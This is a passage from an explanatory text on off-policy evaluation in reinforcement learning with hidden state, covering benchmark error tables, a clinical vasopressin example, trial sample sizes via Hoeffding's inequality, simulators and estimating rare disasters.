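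Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight environments, including a longer version of ModelFail. At each step, one action leads to a state worth +1 and the other to a state worth −1, but the observations don't fully identify the states. The logging policy picks the better action 20% of the time and the target policy 80%. Here are typical errors (root mean square) as a percentage of the true value, with 1,024 episodes per log:

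| Method | 2 steps, reward at each | 16 steps, reward at each | 16 steps, reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logged reward | 200% | 200% | 202% |
| Fitted model | 98% | 64% | 122% |
| Fitted-Q evaluation | 100% | 12% | 202% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 6% | 84% | 161% |
| MAGIC with fitted-Q | 4% | 6% | 179% |
| Q(λ) | 30% | 8% | 19% |

The two policies have opposite values here, so a 200% error means the method returned roughly the logging policy's value. Fitted-Q evaluation did this in the last column, and the short windows did it in the lengthened two-room example.

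The method's error in the middle column, 12%, may be much lower because hidden state hardly matters in that task. If the method predicted the first 15 rewards correctly but predicted the last as if the logging policy had earned it, its error would be about 11%. The same mistake in the two-step task would give an error of 99%, which is also consistent with the reported result.

Q(λ) updates each value using the rest of the logged episode instead of only the next step, and it doesn't multiply action ratios. This probably helped it connect the final reward with earlier actions. But adding noise to the rewards in the last task raised its error from 19% to 118%.

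Voloshin and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. MAGIC with fitted-Q was most often near the top, but it came within 10% of the lowest error in only 30% of their experiments. They also note that off-policy evaluation has no equivalent of a game score for choosing a method's settings. An analyst can run several methods and treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. In the hospital example, importance sampling and an ordinary regression of survival on treatment both give 0.54.

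### More recent tests

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) observes that most algorithms are tested only on simple forms of partial observability, such as missing variables or added Gaussian noise. It offers harder tasks, with problems such as blocked views and opponents with unknown intentions. These tasks are meant for algorithms that learn policies, but their simulators could also generate logs for off-policy evaluation.

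Biswas and colleagues tested their 2026 Bellman-residual method on a task with eight hidden numbers, of which the analyst sees five noisy combinations. The reward depends only on the action and what the analyst sees, and the influence of past disturbances roughly halves every five steps. This task is much easier than one with a hidden room that never changes. They describe the test only as an empirical check of robustness.

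*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that researchers use simulated outcomes because ordinary logs don't show what would have happened after other actions. One of its tests generates recommendation text for contexts from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and scores the text with a simulator trained on real users' ratings. This gives a known answer for comparison, but one that is only as realistic as the simulator.

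### A clinical example

For the rule for starting vasopressin in septic shock, for example, the 95% interval around the estimated advantage accounts for sampling noise but not for the confounding that the researchers acknowledged was possible.

Because the rule would have treated 87% of patients and clinicians treated 31%, their decisions differed for at least 56% of patients. An estimator that uses only patients whose treatment matched the rule would have at most 44% of the records, and fewer once it also accounts for timing.

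The researchers tested the rule on data from outside the hospitals where they developed it. This guards against a result that depends on local habits, but clinicians elsewhere may act on the same unrecorded signs, so the bias could be similar in every dataset.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends sensitivity analysis for clinical logs like these. If the range of possible values is wide, it advises against trusting the estimate without more data to resolve the confounding. If the range is narrow, the estimate is trustworthy according to the paper, but that holds only if the assumed limit on confounding is right. The estimate for vasopressin is a good reason to run a trial, but I would not treat it as a substitute for one.

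### What would a direct trial take?

In a direct trial, we run the target policy and average its returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$ when the number of independent episodes is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives 738 episodes. Jiang notes that such an estimate requires no assumptions about function classes and doesn't depend on the number of states. It is also unaffected by hidden state, memory or the number of steps. If the logged data came from tossing a coin for each of 20 decisions, and the target policy were deterministic and always earned 1, importance sampling would need about 1.6 billion logged episodes for the same precision.

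A trial does more harm if the policy is bad. If a new treatment rule lowered survival by 10 percentage points, testing it on 738 patients would cause about 74 extra deaths. An off-policy estimate can help decide whether a trial is justified and which of many candidate policies to try first. For a website layout or a robot in a padded room, it may be simpler to run the trial.

A staged release limits the damage a bad policy can do. The first 50 episodes give an error of at most 0.19 with 95% confidence, which is enough to detect a disastrous policy but not a 10-point drop. Checking the results repeatedly increases the chance of a false conclusion. A simple correction for five planned checks, which keeps overall confidence at 95%, raises the number of episodes needed for an error of at most 0.05 from 738 to 1,060.

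Choosing the policy at random at the start of each episode also helps. If 10% of episodes use the target policy and the rest use the old one, every history is at least a tenth as likely in the new log as under the target policy, so the density ratio over histories is at most 10, however long the episodes are.

### What can a simulator add?

A simulator lets us run the policy without risk, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. One fitted to the log by treating observations as states would repeat the ModelFail error. Comparing simulated and logged episodes under the logging policy is a useful check, but models that pass it can still give different values for the target policy, as the earlier example with two candidate models showed.

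Simulators also let us return to an earlier state, which Jiang thinks is probably impossible elsewhere. If we do this by copying the computer's entire memory, we also copy the random-number generator, so repeating the same actions always gives the same outcome. To learn how uncertain the future is for a patient with a given record, we need to reproduce the recorded observations and actions instead, so that the outcomes can vary.

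An analyst can also use a simulator to test the estimator itself. In one simulated comparison, Bennett and Kallus included target policies with high and low overlap with the logging policy, and a baseline that treats observations as states. An analyst could run a similar comparison in a simulator that resembles the real problem, with a log as large as the real one. An estimator that fails this test shouldn't be trusted with the real log, but passing is weaker evidence, because the real environment may hide something that the simulator doesn't.

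### What does expected return leave out?

Suppose a new policy has an average return of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the old one, but one in 1,000 of the new policy's episodes ends in a disaster with a return of 0. The disasters lower its average by only about 0.001, so it would rank higher even if the estimates were perfect.

A trial of 738 episodes would have a 48% chance of containing no disaster. If it contained none, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate would still be about one in 250 episodes. We would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

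Giving disasters a return of −100 would make them affect the average more, but returns would then range from −100 to 1, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 7.5 million episodes for an error of 0.05.

A better option is to estimate the disaster rate separately, by setting the reward to 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. All the off-policy methods apply to this reward under the same assumptions. However, if disasters happen only after actions that the logging policy rarely takes, the log may contain none. The log must also record the harm.

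Even an estimate that was exactly right can also become wrong if the environment changes after deployment. If the share of severe cases in the hospital example rose from 50% to 80%, treating everyone would give a survival rate of 58% instead of 70%. Treating no one would give 32%, so the drug would still be the better choice.

The hospital's records don't include severity, but the hospital could notice the change through the current reading $y$, which would equal 1 for 68% of patients instead of 50%. Because the reading comes before the treatment decision, the new policy couldn't have caused that difference. Comparing the first observations of new and logged episodes is a simple check after release, though it won't detect a change that leaves those observations the same.
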